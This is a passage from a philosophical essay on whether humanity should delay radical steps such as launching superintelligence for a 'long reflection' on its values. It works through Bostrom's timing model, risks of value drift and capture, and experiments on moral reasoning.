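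However, if people alive now had even a 1% chance of surviving into that era, they might gain an astronomical amount, and would need technology to advance quickly enough to save them. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, should always choose safety over speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives.

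In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when existing people should want superintelligence if they consider only their own interests. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

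(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. Bostrom's fuller model sets the yearly death rate at *m*₀ = 1/40 before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, so a launch after *t* years fails with probability *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Expected remaining life is then

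*L*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest counts the years after a launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see it and the chance that it succeeds. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at once if this is zero or less.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. People should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk will have fallen to about 19%. A longer wait would make the launch safer still, but those who died in the meantime would lose more than the others gained. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

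| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if research is fast, and is often pointless if research is very slow. Refining the model changes the numbers but not this pattern. In the case with the 9.4-year wait, discounting later years by 3% annually lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less as their lives get longer, the wait rises to 8.4 years.

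Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, developers should follow an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom's two papers differ greatly on how much delay a reduction in risk justifies. In the 2026 model, if a launch is already almost safe, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. Delaying the launch by a year subtracts about 34 years, because 2.5% of people die before they can gain 1,400 years, which is only slightly offset by the extra year everyone else lives before the launch. Removing one percentage point of risk therefore justifies about five months of delay, compared with more than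 ten million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

Existing people would also disagree about when to launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them have less time to wait for a safer one, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. Bostrom rejects the objection that seventy years is a full life and that the young should count for more because they have not had theirs. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

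The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper complained that its calculation is technically correct but assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. One such problem appears in the simplest model, where Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then still raise average life expectancy slightly if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, though few people would accept that exchange. Bostrom replied to critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also acknowledges that existing people may care about future generations, which his model leaves out.

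The strength of the person-affecting objection to moral reflection depends on what the reflection postpones. Ord would delay settling other galaxies but not curing diseases. A cancer patient loses little if nobody launches a starship, but a ban on AI that could find a cure might shorten her life by decades. Delay would also harm existing people much less if researchers had already cured ageing by other means, bringing death rates down to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an initial risk of 80%, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18, or to about 34 if people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

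### Harms that continue

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom's model already includes these deaths, so adding them would count them twice. But it leaves out animal suffering, which he mentions as one of the harms of going without superintelligence. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food. At that rate, they would slaughter another eight trillion during a century's delay.

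People can act against such harms while they continue to reflect. If nearly everyone agrees that a practice is wrong, they can end it and go on debating harder questions. In 2018, MacAskill hoped that humanity would deal with poverty and other severe problems before a long reflection.

Disputed harms are more difficult. How much a chicken's suffering matters is one of the questions people would be reflecting on, and if they keep farming as they do now until they have an answer, chickens will keep suffering in the meantime. Henry's reasoning about the Paris forests suggests stopping factory farming during that time, unless the benefits given up are large enough. People could resume farming this way later, but they couldn't undo the suffering. The argument offers little support for intervening to help wild animals, because reducing their suffering on a large scale might mean remaking ecosystems,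 which is the kind of irreversible step that a period of reflection would postpone.

For a total utilitarian, even these harms are small compared with the future. Today's eight billion people are less than one ten-trillionth of the 10^23 who, by Bostrom's cautious estimate, could live in the supercluster. Someone who thinks later people's happiness cannot compensate present victims will reject the comparison, however large the future is. Delay may also prevent harm, since settlers might spread factory farming to other planets. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that they might spread wild animal suffering too.

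### Catastrophe during the wait

For anyone concerned with the whole future, the risk of catastrophe matters far more than the stars lost to delay. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* estimates that failing to use the universe's resources for a decade might reduce the attainable value by a billionth, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period would reduce it by a thousandth, a million times as much. In 2003 this comparison supported putting safety ahead of speed. But it counts against a long reflection if humanity would be in more danger while it waited than after it acted.

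Suppose reflection lasts *T* years with a yearly extinction risk of *h*, and would multiply the expected value of the future by *g* if humanity survived. Waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − *h*)^*T* × *g* > 1,

so *h* must be below about ln(*g*)/*T*. In the earlier worked model, leaving aside drift, capture and delay, reflection raised the value of the future by 28% for a society 60% confident in its moral view and by about 5% for one that was 90% confident. The largest yearly risks that would leave waiting worthwhile are roughly these:

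| Length of wait | If reflection adds 28% | If reflection adds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 40 | 1 in 200 |
| 100 years | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Natural risk, which Ord estimates at about one in a million per year, is well within all these limits. It would still add up to 1% over 10,000 years, a thousand times the loss of cosmic resources at Christiano's higher rate. But Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, or about 1 in 550 per year. If that rate continued, the less confident society should wait no more than about 136 years and the more confident one no more than about 27. Humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving for 10,000.

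These numbers support Ord's decision to put existential security before the long reflection. A society that expects to last until the stars die must keep its yearly risk extraordinarily low. *What is existential security* gives the example of a yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. During a reflection of 10,000 years, the yearly risk could be far higher than that, but it would still have to be far lower than Ord thinks it is now.

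The limits in the table assume that acting at once would end the danger, perhaps because no single disaster could reach settlements around many stars. If people would face the same dangerous centuries either way, that danger would not count against reflection.

Nobody knows the true yearly risk of extinction, and this uncertainty makes humanity more likely to survive a long wait than the average risk implies. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or one in a million. At the average, about 1 in 2,000, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Its actual chance would be about 50%, because it would almost certainly survive if the lower figure were true. *The discount rate is not zero* describes the climate economist Martin Weitzman's general result that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. Even so, a 28% gain is far too small to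 justify a 50% chance of extinction.

It may be better not to fix the length of the wait in advance. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares a steady background danger with the one-off risk of deploying advanced AI. In the model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work improves its prospects by a larger proportion than another year of background danger reduces them. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a deployment risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and he expects selfish actors who value their own survival to accept a higher one.

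People could apply the same rule to moral inquiry. Suppose the first century of reflection would raise the expected value of the future by 10%, and each later century would add half as much as the one before. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% per century, people should stop after four centuries. If it were 1 in 10,000 per century, they should stop after ten. Even with no risk of catastrophe, losing a billionth of the future's value each year would justify stopping after about twenty. Reflecting for 10,000 years makes sense only if the gains shrink more slowly than this, or if an important discovery might come very late.

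### Fitting more thought into less time

AI might reduce these harms by shortening the delay. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might fit 1,000 years of reflection into a few, which would leave humanity in danger for much less time. At the yearly risk implied by Ord's one-in-six estimate, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving for five years. At today's death rate, about 310 million people would die in five years, compared with 62 billion over 1,000.

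This reply is weaker if the danger comes from new technology rather than the passage of time. AI that speeds up moral philosophy would probably speed up weapons research too. If people made a thousand years' worth of dangerous discoveries in five years, they might face a thousand years' worth of risk.

Human deliberation may also be too slow. In the discussion of Christiano's 2021 proposal, one commenter accepted that deliberation at computer speed would be much faster than space travel. But the commenter argued that any process that depended on biological humans could take so long that settling space as fast as possible would mean starting before it had finished. Once the ships had left, some travellers could never again communicate with people who had gone elsewhere, so humanity could no longer deliberate together.

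Christiano agreed that biological humans deliberate slowly. His best guess, though he did not think it very likely, was that some people would take years or decades to decide how to use their share of the world's resources. Before then, agreements reached quickly would keep them from falling far behind faster competitors.

Humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting for the slowest to finish deliberating. If it lost a billionth of its potential each year, it would lose a hundred-millionth in ten years. A single group could lose much more if whoever reaches a star first may keep it. A group that deliberated for ten years while its rivals launched ships might lose every nearby star. Christiano expected people to give up that rule and coordinate closely across the world before they settled space. If they did not, each group would have a reason to hurry even if all of them would rather wait.

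## Whether reflection improves values or merely changes them

People who postpone a decision in order to think will probably end up with different values, but not always better ones. Suppose a state's founding convention leaves the meaning of "person" open, and three hundred years later the state decides that apes are persons and people with severe dementia are not. Its citizens are sure that their ancestors were confused. They may have learned something, or their values may have drifted because of fashion or habit rather than good reasons. The case for waiting depends on which is more likely, even if nobody tries to manipulate the debate.

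### Telling learning from drift

A moral realist can say that learning, unlike drift, brings people closer to the moral truth. People can't use this as a test, because anyone who could check their values against the truth would not need to reflect. Anti-realists have no independent truth to check against. Realists and anti-realists both need some sign of learning that they can recognise without already knowing which values they should reach.

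People's advance approval of a process is one possible sign that the changes it produces count as learning, but people can approve a terrible process or refuse a good one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who cheerfully agrees to look at a pattern of whirling pixels, unaware that it can make viewers believe anything. Few slaveholders would have agreed to spend a year listening to the people they enslaved, but one who ended up doing so and changed his mind would still have learned something.

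Approving of a change afterwards is weaker evidence that it was an improvement, because people judge the change by the values it gave them. If brainwashing left a woman caring only about paperclips, she would think it had shown her what matters. Parfit's Russian nobleman fears as a young man that he will lose his socialism, and in middle age he is content to have lost it. People may also regret a change that came from real learning, as when someone finds out how farm animals live and wishes she had never looked.

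It seems more promising to ask whether people changed their minds for reasons. As a hard case, Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She could regard the book as brainwashing or as a better view of life, and she knows she would choose the second after reading it. One refinement, which Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could talk people into anything. The novel passes this test because it works only as an argument for egoism. Love of one's home town fails it because most people would have become just as attached to another town if they had grown up there. People can also learn without hearing a new reason. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man about to spend $10,000 on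 a grand piano already knows the money could save several lives, but he would want to give it away if he imagined more vividly what saving them meant.

The last test is whether people reach the same view from many starting points. Suppose everyone who tries a machine that produces bliss comes to regard time in it as the highest good, simply because it rewards their brains so strongly. Egoists, monks and utilitarians would all agree, but perhaps only because human brains share a weakness. Disagreement doesn't prove drift either, since two people may learn different things from different lives.

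The machine could pass all four tests. A curious person might agree beforehand to try it, approve of the result, cite her new knowledge of pleasure as a reason and find that every other user agreed. Carlsmith asks whether she would have become an addict or discovered how good these experiences are for her, and he doubts that the question has an answer. A change that fails several of the tests still deserves suspicion, even though passing all four does not rule out a mistake.

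### Many ways to idealise a person

Anti-realists often try to explain moral mistakes in terms of idealised values. Carlsmith examines a version of this view, which he had roughly held himself, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealisation procedure. The procedure therefore creates the standard rather than merely detecting it. This view explains how someone can be wrong about her own values. For example, a woman might be passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she was only trying to impress a friend.

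It is hard to say which reflection procedure counts. Carlsmith compares people with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one part of its program. Its builders could give it more knowledge and intelligence, then check that the goal was still the same. Humans have no separate part to check, because their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together. The procedure is also supposed to determine what their values are, so nobody can choose one by checking that it leaves those values unchanged.

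Perhaps the facts could determine which procedure for reflection is right. The most natural choice is to give the person full information, but she might have to become something very strange to hold it all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This being wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, carrying out a computation that it cannot explain to an ordinary human and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which his enlarged self tells him would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether this being is a wiser version of himself or an alien.

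Full information would also leave many choices open. Someone would have to decide in what order to learn the facts, and how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with intuitions about particular cases. In science, people can prefer whichever method tends to find the truth, but on this view of value there is no truth to find until someone has chosen the method. Carlsmith adds that if a person cannot work out from some of the facts what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them may not help.

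She could instead use whichever procedure she favours now. But she may be torn between procedures, or her preference may change with the weather, her breakfast or the books she has read. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should take priority over everything else she cares about. If her favourite procedure required her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

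Choosing a reflection procedure by asking which one a person would favour if she were idealised is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one the best voting system would select. Many procedures, including brainwashing, would lead the people who undergo them to approve of them. Adding checks doesn't settle which procedure to use. Even if ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step, one could still ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

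Carlsmith considers two replies. Different procedures might converge after all, or people might tolerate some disagreement between them, as they do with other vague ideas. He accepts that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so he can be confident that these aren't good aims for him. Reflection may therefore be better at ruling values out than at picking one set. If ninety-five of a hundred reasonable procedures condemned a practice, but the procedures split evenly over how large the population should be, people would have much better grounds for ending the practice than for choosing a population size.

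Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are only advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. He argues that at some point people have to create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical self can do this for them.

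Realists can avoid part of this argument by saying that the best procedure is the one most likely to find the moral truth. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) compares the search for values to factorising an enormous number. Even an excellent method might run for a century and still give the wrong answer because it missed a factor. Another commenter objects that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, whereas on views like the one Carlsmith examines, the method determines the answer. The comparison therefore suits realism better, though there is no check for a proposed moral truth comparable to dividing by a proposed factor.

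### How values can drift while people think

The best ideas don't always spread the most. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks borrows Richard Dawkins's comparison between the spread of ideas and natural selection. Ideas that help their believers survive tend to spread, but so do ideas that are fun to believe, make believers look good, or help them demand resources together or shame people who disagree. Larks argues that a long reflection without war, population growth or expansion into space would weaken the link between an idea's spread and its believers' survival. People would still choose some ideas for good reasons, but the other advantages would remain and might come to dominate.

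Over centuries, even a tiny advantage in catchiness could decide which moral view prevails. Suppose 1% of people hold a catchy but mistaken view, and the ratio of believers to everyone else grows by 1% a year. After about 460 years, half the population would hold it. At 0.1% a year, this would take about 4,600 years, less than half of the 10,000-year reflection that MacAskill once imagined. Good arguments could reverse the trend, but only if they had a larger effect than catchiness.

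Wei Dai is especially worried about beliefs that people hold partly as signals. Opinions, like clothes, can show that someone is loyal, clever or virtuous, and they can go in and out of fashion for no good reason. The standards people use to judge arguments may change in the same way. He suggests that some groups happened on good standards by chance and then spread them through conquest and trade. If so, a society that no longer had to compete would have nothing to correct its standards if they got worse. New technology can also disrupt these standards without anyone intending it, as he thinks cable news and social media have.

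Dai's father lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to tell him to watch for the next one. Dai once thought it absurd to worry about this in the West, but he no longer does. Another participant replied that such upheavals tend to pass, while longer trends continue, such as the rejection of slavery and torture as societies grow richer. Dai answered that a society in the middle of a long reflection might already have the technology to make its values permanent. If people caught up in an upheaval used that technology, an upheaval that would otherwise have faded after ten years could decide the future.

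Practical life may also keep people's thinking honest. Larks argues that war, commerce and engineering reward people who understand the world, and that the habits they learn there, such as following a chain of logic, also help in moral philosophy. A firm loses money when it ignores reality, whereas an academic may lose nothing by making the same fashionable mistake as colleagues. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments against each other, having already decided that they were the deserving ones. Larks doubts that a rule against lying would help much, because people can also rerun an analysis until it gives the answer they want, or avoid thoughts that might get them into trouble.

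As Larks recognises, one could object that success in the physical world is weak evidence of what is right. Competition removes beliefs that make people lose, whether those beliefs are true or false, kind or cruel. The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries under such competition. Competition might therefore protect a society's grasp of logic and fact while making its values worse.

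Larks is also criticising a severe version of the long reflection, with harsh limits on growth, and accepts that its supporters may have meant something milder. Ord, replying to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, repeats that he would delay only radical steps, including building superintelligence. Under such a delay, engineers would still have to build bridges that stood up, and firms would still go bankrupt. Larks's criticism applies more strongly to proposals that would free people from having to support or defend themselves.

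The order in which a person hears arguments could lead her astray, even if she thinks carefully and honestly. In a comment on Larks's essay, Lukas Gloor describes a model in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they bring all their beliefs into balance. Suppose one argument moves a woman two points towards liberty, another moves her two points towards equality, and each time she reaches a settled view she becomes one point more attached to it. If she hears the argument for liberty first, she settles at three points towards liberty. The argument for equality then moves her back to one, still on the side of liberty. If she heard the same arguments in the opposite order, she would end up on the side of equality, even though she followed her reasons at every step.

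Gloor also argues that people might think differently in a world without emergencies. He quotes Nate Soares's claim that serious altruists are often driven by a kind of desperation, because they would happily spend their lives on the world's hundredth biggest problem if there weren't ninety-nine bigger ones. A long reflection would begin after humanity had dealt with most such problems, so moral inquiry might feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a novel. Gloor thinks this could be good or bad. Calm people may judge more fairly, but many abolitionists formed their convictions while trying to stop a horror around them, and calmer people might not have cared enough to notice it.

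He adds that the strangeness of the situation could cause mistakes. People who had reflected for too long might have a breakdown, or impulsively lock in a set of values to be done with it. Others might run an experiment to learn about pleasure, spend centuries inside it and forget what they had wanted to find out. He thinks these failures are avoidable in theory but may be hard to avoid in practice.

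### How much value bad deliberation could cost

In a 2021 exchange, Wei Dai asked Paul Christiano what share of the future's potential value humanity would lose because people deliberated badly, either by never abandoning a bad idea or by falling for one and then having AI systems lock it in. Dai guessed "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the easier failures but expected it to do little about the harder ones.

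Christiano and Dai disagree mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at thinking when people are safe and prosperous. He argued that violence or insecure property played an essential part in many historical cases of decline, and that his proposal would remove both. Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence about permanent decline, because nobody can see the far future. But he saw severe decline already under way, including among people he had trusted to think clearly, and wanted to know what would make them "snap out of" it.

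These guesses would lead to different decisions in the worked model of fixing and waiting. In that model, a society 60% confident in its moral view could expect 64% of the best possible value if it fixed that view at once. If waiting lost 20% of the value, as Christiano's figures suggest, the society should wait, because it would keep 80%. If waiting lost more than half, it should fix its view. A society 90% confident could expect 91% from fixing its view, which is more than it would keep by waiting under either estimate.

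Using the estimates this way is too simple, however. Christiano said the main cause of the first 10% was people's ability to lock in a poor view, so much of this loss would come from fixing values too soon. Dai's estimate also included people who lock in bad beliefs. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai complains that people are bad at philosophy and fail to realise it. A society that took this seriously could hardly claim to be 90% sure of its moral view, so his pessimism is a better argument for improving how people think than for locking in their current beliefs.

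Neither man derived his figure from data, and Christiano warned that the boundaries between the categories were fuzzy. He still thought bad deliberation was about as important a problem as AI alignment, but guessed that it received ten to a hundred times less investment.

### Evidence from real deliberation

Training in ethics does not seem to stop the order in which people read moral cases from affecting their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person, and the other was to push a hiker into its path, which would kill the hiker. The two actions got the same rating from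 24% of participants who read the sidetrack case first and 45% of those who read the pushing case first.

The philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, including those who said they had stable opinions on such cases. Among the 99 professors specialising in ethics, some of whom read about a trapdoor instead of a push, the share who gave both actions the same rating went from 26% to 56%. Wording mattered as well. In a problem about a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives, 79% of philosophers chose a gamble over a certain result when they read how many people would die, but 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved.

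Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. That is discouraging, but they typically spent only about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, so the result is almost no evidence about what a year of argument would do. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings on order.

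Order also influenced some judgements more than others. It moved the average rating of the sidetrack case by a full point on a seven-point scale, but that of the pushing case by only about a third of a point. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2025 study, found the same pattern when people decided two legal applications. Participants tended to grant one application if they read it first and refuse it if they read it second, but order hardly changed their decisions on the other. The order of arguments may therefore matter most for questions people are unsure about, which are the questions a long reflection would be meant to address.

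These shifts may not be errors. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) discusses Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's suggestion that people are reasoning consistently. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may see no relevant difference in the sidetrack case and condemn that too. On this reading, people in the experiments were learning. Rehren and Blunden point out that other explanations also fit the results. They also consider the shifts too small to explain changes as large as the rejection of slavery, unless small changes last and accumulate.

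Deliberative polls give people longer to think. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then bring them together, often for a weekend, to read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, they survey the same people again.

The second survey can show that opinions have changed, but not that they have improved. Bringing political opponents closer together, for example, would be an improvement only if the truth lay between them. A similar weekend in 1850 might have brought abolitionists closer to slaveholders. The participants also return to ordinary life afterwards. A society engaged in a long reflection would have no outside world to return to, and its members would be debating with people shaped by the same debate.

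Another experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article arguing against eating meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch an optional film. The other did the same with material on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

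The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other. The result surprised Schwitzgebel, who had predicted no detectable effect because ethics professors seem to behave no better than their colleagues. In a separate test with free meal vouchers, 90% of the students who used one bought meat in both groups, though only a third of the vouchers were used. Students who had read about charity were, if anything, less inclined than the others to give up luxuries.

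The first experiment could not show what had changed the students' behaviour, because all the instructors who taught the meat classes were vegetarians and the film showed factory farms. A second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used instructors with varied diets and showed the film to only half the students. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on what they bought.

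These studies show that brief moral discussion can change behaviour, but the change may not last. The effect in the first experiment lasted at least several weeks, and the pandemic cut short the follow-up of the second group. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Andrew Jalil and others taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then returned almost to its old level within the academic year. The changes produced by a long reflection would need to last hundreds of times longer.

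The meat experiments also don't test whether the students' values improved. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. This agreement let the researchers predict the direction of change and call it good. There would be no such agreement to measure progress against on the questions that a long reflection would have to settle.

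Historical evidence covers longer periods but is much harder to interpret. Rehren and Blunden argue that to show reasoning caused the rejection of slavery, one would need evidence that the people who learned relevant facts were the same people who changed their moral views, and that they learned the facts first. One would also have to rule out causes such as growing wealth or social pressure, which might have changed both people's knowledge and their moral views. Historians have no surveys of this kind. Even for the present, Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that track whether moral views changed by reasoning stay changed. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. The evidence therefore gives little support to the expectation that reflection will improve values over centuries, though it does not show that reflection fails to do so.

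### More reflection or less

*For A Deep Reflection* gives an argument that does not depend on such evidence. Anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve big decisions should presumably want less of it, since it would be a strange coincidence if people now reflected exactly the right amount. Most people don't want humanity to put less thought into its largest decisions, so they should favour more. The essay acknowledges that people sometimes think hard and still get the wrong answer, but argues that more reflection should lead to better decisions on average.

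The argument works against someone who says the present amount of reflection is ideal but gives no reason. It is less effective against someone who doesn't know whether more reflection would help or harm, because that person has no reason to prefer less. It also treats all reflection as the same kind. A person might want more practical experiments and fewer abstract arguments, or more discussion between strangers and less among like-minded friends. Even if a little more reflection would help, a hundred times more might not; one reader of the essay warned that errors build up in long chains of reasoning.

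A simple model shows when more reflection would help. Suppose a society holds either the right view or a wrong one on some question. In each century of reflection, it corrects a wrong view with probability *f* and loses a right one with probability *l*. Whatever view it starts with, its chance of being right gradually approaches

*f* / (*f* + *l*).

If *f* is 10% and *l* is 2%, the limit is about 83%. Over a thousand years, the society's chance of being right would rise from 60% to about 77% on one question and fall from 90% to about 85% on another. If *f* and *l* are both 10%, the limit is 50%, so even a chance that starts at 60% falls.

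In this model, some people should favour less reflection. A delegate who is 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong can want to stop reopening that question while supporting centuries of debate about apes. Also in this model, a record of changing values is weak evidence about whether reflection improves them, because a society that corrects many errors and one that drifts at random may change their minds equally often. Telling them apart would require knowing how many of the changes were improvements, which is what is in dispute.

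Ord bases his optimism on history. Replying to Dai, he says that humanity has made dramatic moral progress over the last three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about such things. He argues that if people remove the traps they could get stuck in and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years, "we should get there". He is wary of giving the process a formal structure, because people might get stuck in that too.

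Dai also hopes this progress can continue, but he calls it mysterious and does not think more time would be enough. People would bring to any reflection their hunger for status, their poor judgement of their own abilities and their weakness for plausible philosophical arguments. *The Long (Self-)Correction* therefore proposes a long effort, which might fail, to correct these flaws. Ord replies that he sees this effort as part of the long reflection, not an alternative to it.

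Ord and Dai still disagree about when humanity would be safe. Ord would secure humanity first and then reflect, although he accepts that people would have to deal with some traps along the way. Dai thinks humanity will not be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because until then it could permanently settle on a bad view or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. If the chance of either happening were 1% per century, humanity would have a 63% chance of getting stuck within 10,000 years, however well it reasoned the rest of the time. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai worries that those people would have the same flaws that created the traps.

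## How reflection could be captured

A society's values can also change because somebody steers them. *Capture* occurs when a party with its own ends, such as a government, a church, a company or an AI system, controls a reflection procedure or its result. Unlike drift, capture involves someone who can try again if the first attempt fails. The participants may not notice it, since they still meet, argue and vote.

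Suppose the founding convention leaves the meaning of "person" open and sets up an assembly to settle it over the next century. A party that wanted a particular answer could choose the assembly's members and agenda, supply the arguments and advice they hear, or decide when they stop deliberating.

### Agenda, advice and ending

The choice of members can decide the assembly's conclusion in advance. If it had to decide whether digital workers are persons, and only their owners could be members, the owners' interests would influence every argument. Even well-meant choices of members have an effect. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor points out that people who reflect together may try to impress each other, or grow more sympathetic to the values of those they love.

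If a lottery chose the members, control of the agenda could still be enough. Suppose the assembly has three equal blocs, which rank three definitions of "person" as follows:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | Humans only | Humans and apes | All sentient beings |
| Gradualists | Humans and apes | All sentient beings | Humans only |
| Purists, who think a line just after apes is arbitrary | All sentient beings | Humans only | Humans and apes |

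"Humans only" beats "humans and apes" by two blocs to one, "humans and apes" beats "all sentient beings", and "all sentient beings" beats "humans only". If the chair holds a vote between two of the definitions and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, as long as members vote for what they prefer. The chair can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's mind.

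Someone who controls the advice people receive can capture their reflection without controlling the agenda. For example, the owners of digital workers could mislead people by paying for every study of whether those workers suffer and publishing only the studies that found no sign of it, even if each published study were accurate.

Whoever decides when reflection ends can wait until their preferred view has a majority. Suppose one definition has a 30% chance of commanding a majority in any given decade, independently of the others. If the convention fixes the date of the final vote, that definition has a 30% chance of winning. If its supporters can call the vote in any of ten decades, its chance is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Real majorities tend to last from one decade to the next, so the advantage would be smaller. People who benefit from the present rule can gain just as much by prolonging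 reflection. Slaveholders who were losing the argument about personhood, for example, could have tried to delay abolition by asking for another century of research.

### Persuasion as inquiry and as contest

Under Paul Christiano's plan, AI systems would compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate, so a rival couldn't use wealth or an army to change their conclusions. But Christiano admits that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are deliberating. Alice needs to hear from Bob because he has had experiences she hasn't, and because a good way to evaluate a view is to hear someone who takes it seriously argue for it. But Bob can use the same conversation to filter what he tells her, mislead her or play on her fears. Each of them then has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, which may push them to rely on AI systems they don't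 yet trust. Christiano doesn't think solving alignment would remove this problem, and he doubts that anyone could completely separate deliberation from competition.

One reader of his proposal worried that persuasion might become so powerful that one person could never tell whether another was sincere. Small groups whose members trusted each other could still think together, but outsiders would have no reason to believe what they reported.

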